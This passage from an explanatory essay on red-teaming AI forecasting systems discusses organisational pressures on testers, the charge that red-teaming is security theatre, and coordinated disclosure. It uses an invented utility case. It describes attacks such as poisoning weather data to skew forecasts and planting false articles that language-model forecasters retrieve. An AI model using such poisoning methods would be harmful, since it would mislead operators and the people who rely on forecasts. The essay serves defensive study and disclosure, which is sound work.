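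Ren and colleagues found two less obvious problems. First, some organisations tested only what regulators checked, such as whether a chatbot would repeat any of several thousand banned terms. An engineer at an online retailer admitted that the company aimed to be the second least compliant, since regulators would go after the worst. Second, testers who worked closely with developers tended to look for faults where the developers expected them. One manager told testers to skip published attacks, assuming engineers had already fixed them. A utility that made this assumption might never test its forecasting system with yesterday's temperatures or readings from a stuck sensor.

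The study is small, and more than half of the participants had less than a year's experience of red-teaming. It mainly gives the testers' side, and managers might have had good reasons for stopping some attacks. It can't show how common these problems are, least of all among utilities or weather services. But the pressures it describes, such as deadlines and embarrassment, exist in any organisation with a product to release.

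Ren and colleagues recommend starting red-teaming early in development, when changes are easier to make. For the utility, that means asking about the single weather service before building the model around it. The utility should also let the red team report directly to the head of risk, and require a written reason from anyone who stops an exercise.

### Is red-teaming security theatre?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) raised the charge that red-teaming can be security theatre, a measure that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. They found that organisations used the term "red-teaming" for very different activities, often with vague goals, and that it was unclear what decisions the results led to. An organisation can therefore announce that it has red-teamed a system without revealing what it tested or whether it fixed anything. Companies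 also have a reason to keep results private, since publishing them may damage their reputation.

Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private, but object to presenting it as a cure for every risk. Practitioners partly agree. Microsoft's red team, for example, aims only to make attacks more expensive. Evaluators also have few alternatives. Mahendran and colleagues note that, according to NIST, evaluators turn to red-teaming because there are no standard benchmarks for poisoning and evasion.

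Red-teaming is easier to defend for forecasting systems than for chatbots, because the effect of an attack can be measured as a number. The utility can show that false temperatures lowered the forecast by 34 megawatts on the worst days, and that an informed attacker could later lower it by only 16 megawatts on average. Anyone with the data can check these figures. The Austin exercise by Wallace and colleagues was crude, but it identified a missing check that would have cost little to add.

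The criticism still applies to an exercise that ends with a report. If the utility had filed its finding and kept buying power the same way, the red-teaming would have been theatre, however good the measurements. A reader of a company's safety claims can ask which decision changed, who retested the system and whether the second attacker knew about the defence. Even good answers would not prove that red-teaming prevents losses, because nobody seems to have compared red-teamed forecasting systems with similar ones that were not red-teamed.

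### Publishing an attack

Publishing an attack warns other operators and lets researchers check the result, but it also shows attackers how to carry it out. Ueyama and colleagues, for example, needed the original code to rerun the GenCast attack and find that it produced physically unrealistic results. The claim about 0.1% of measurements would also have been harder to examine without the code.

Mahendran and colleagues acknowledge the danger but think that openness in weather forecasting is usually worth the risk. Designing the GenCast attack required knowledge of the model and of how weather services process and check their data, and much of that knowledge is public. But an attacker would normally still have to break into a protected system to use the attack.

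That argument is weaker for language-model forecasters, because anyone can publish a false article without breaking into anything. Withholding the articles used in a test would also give little protection, since a language model can write new ones in seconds. It makes more sense to withhold details that would help someone attack a particular operator, such as which small news sites its searches tend to return, until the operator has had time to respond.

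Computer security researchers commonly report weaknesses through coordinated disclosure. They tell the affected company privately, agree on a date with it, and publish after that date whether or not the company has acted. In the invented case, the utility should first tell the weather service, whose other customers may have the same weakness. It could then warn other utilities and later publish the test method and results without naming the service. It should not publish its exact limit of 1 degree, because the trader would then know how far he can go, but in its own tests it should assume he already knows the limit.
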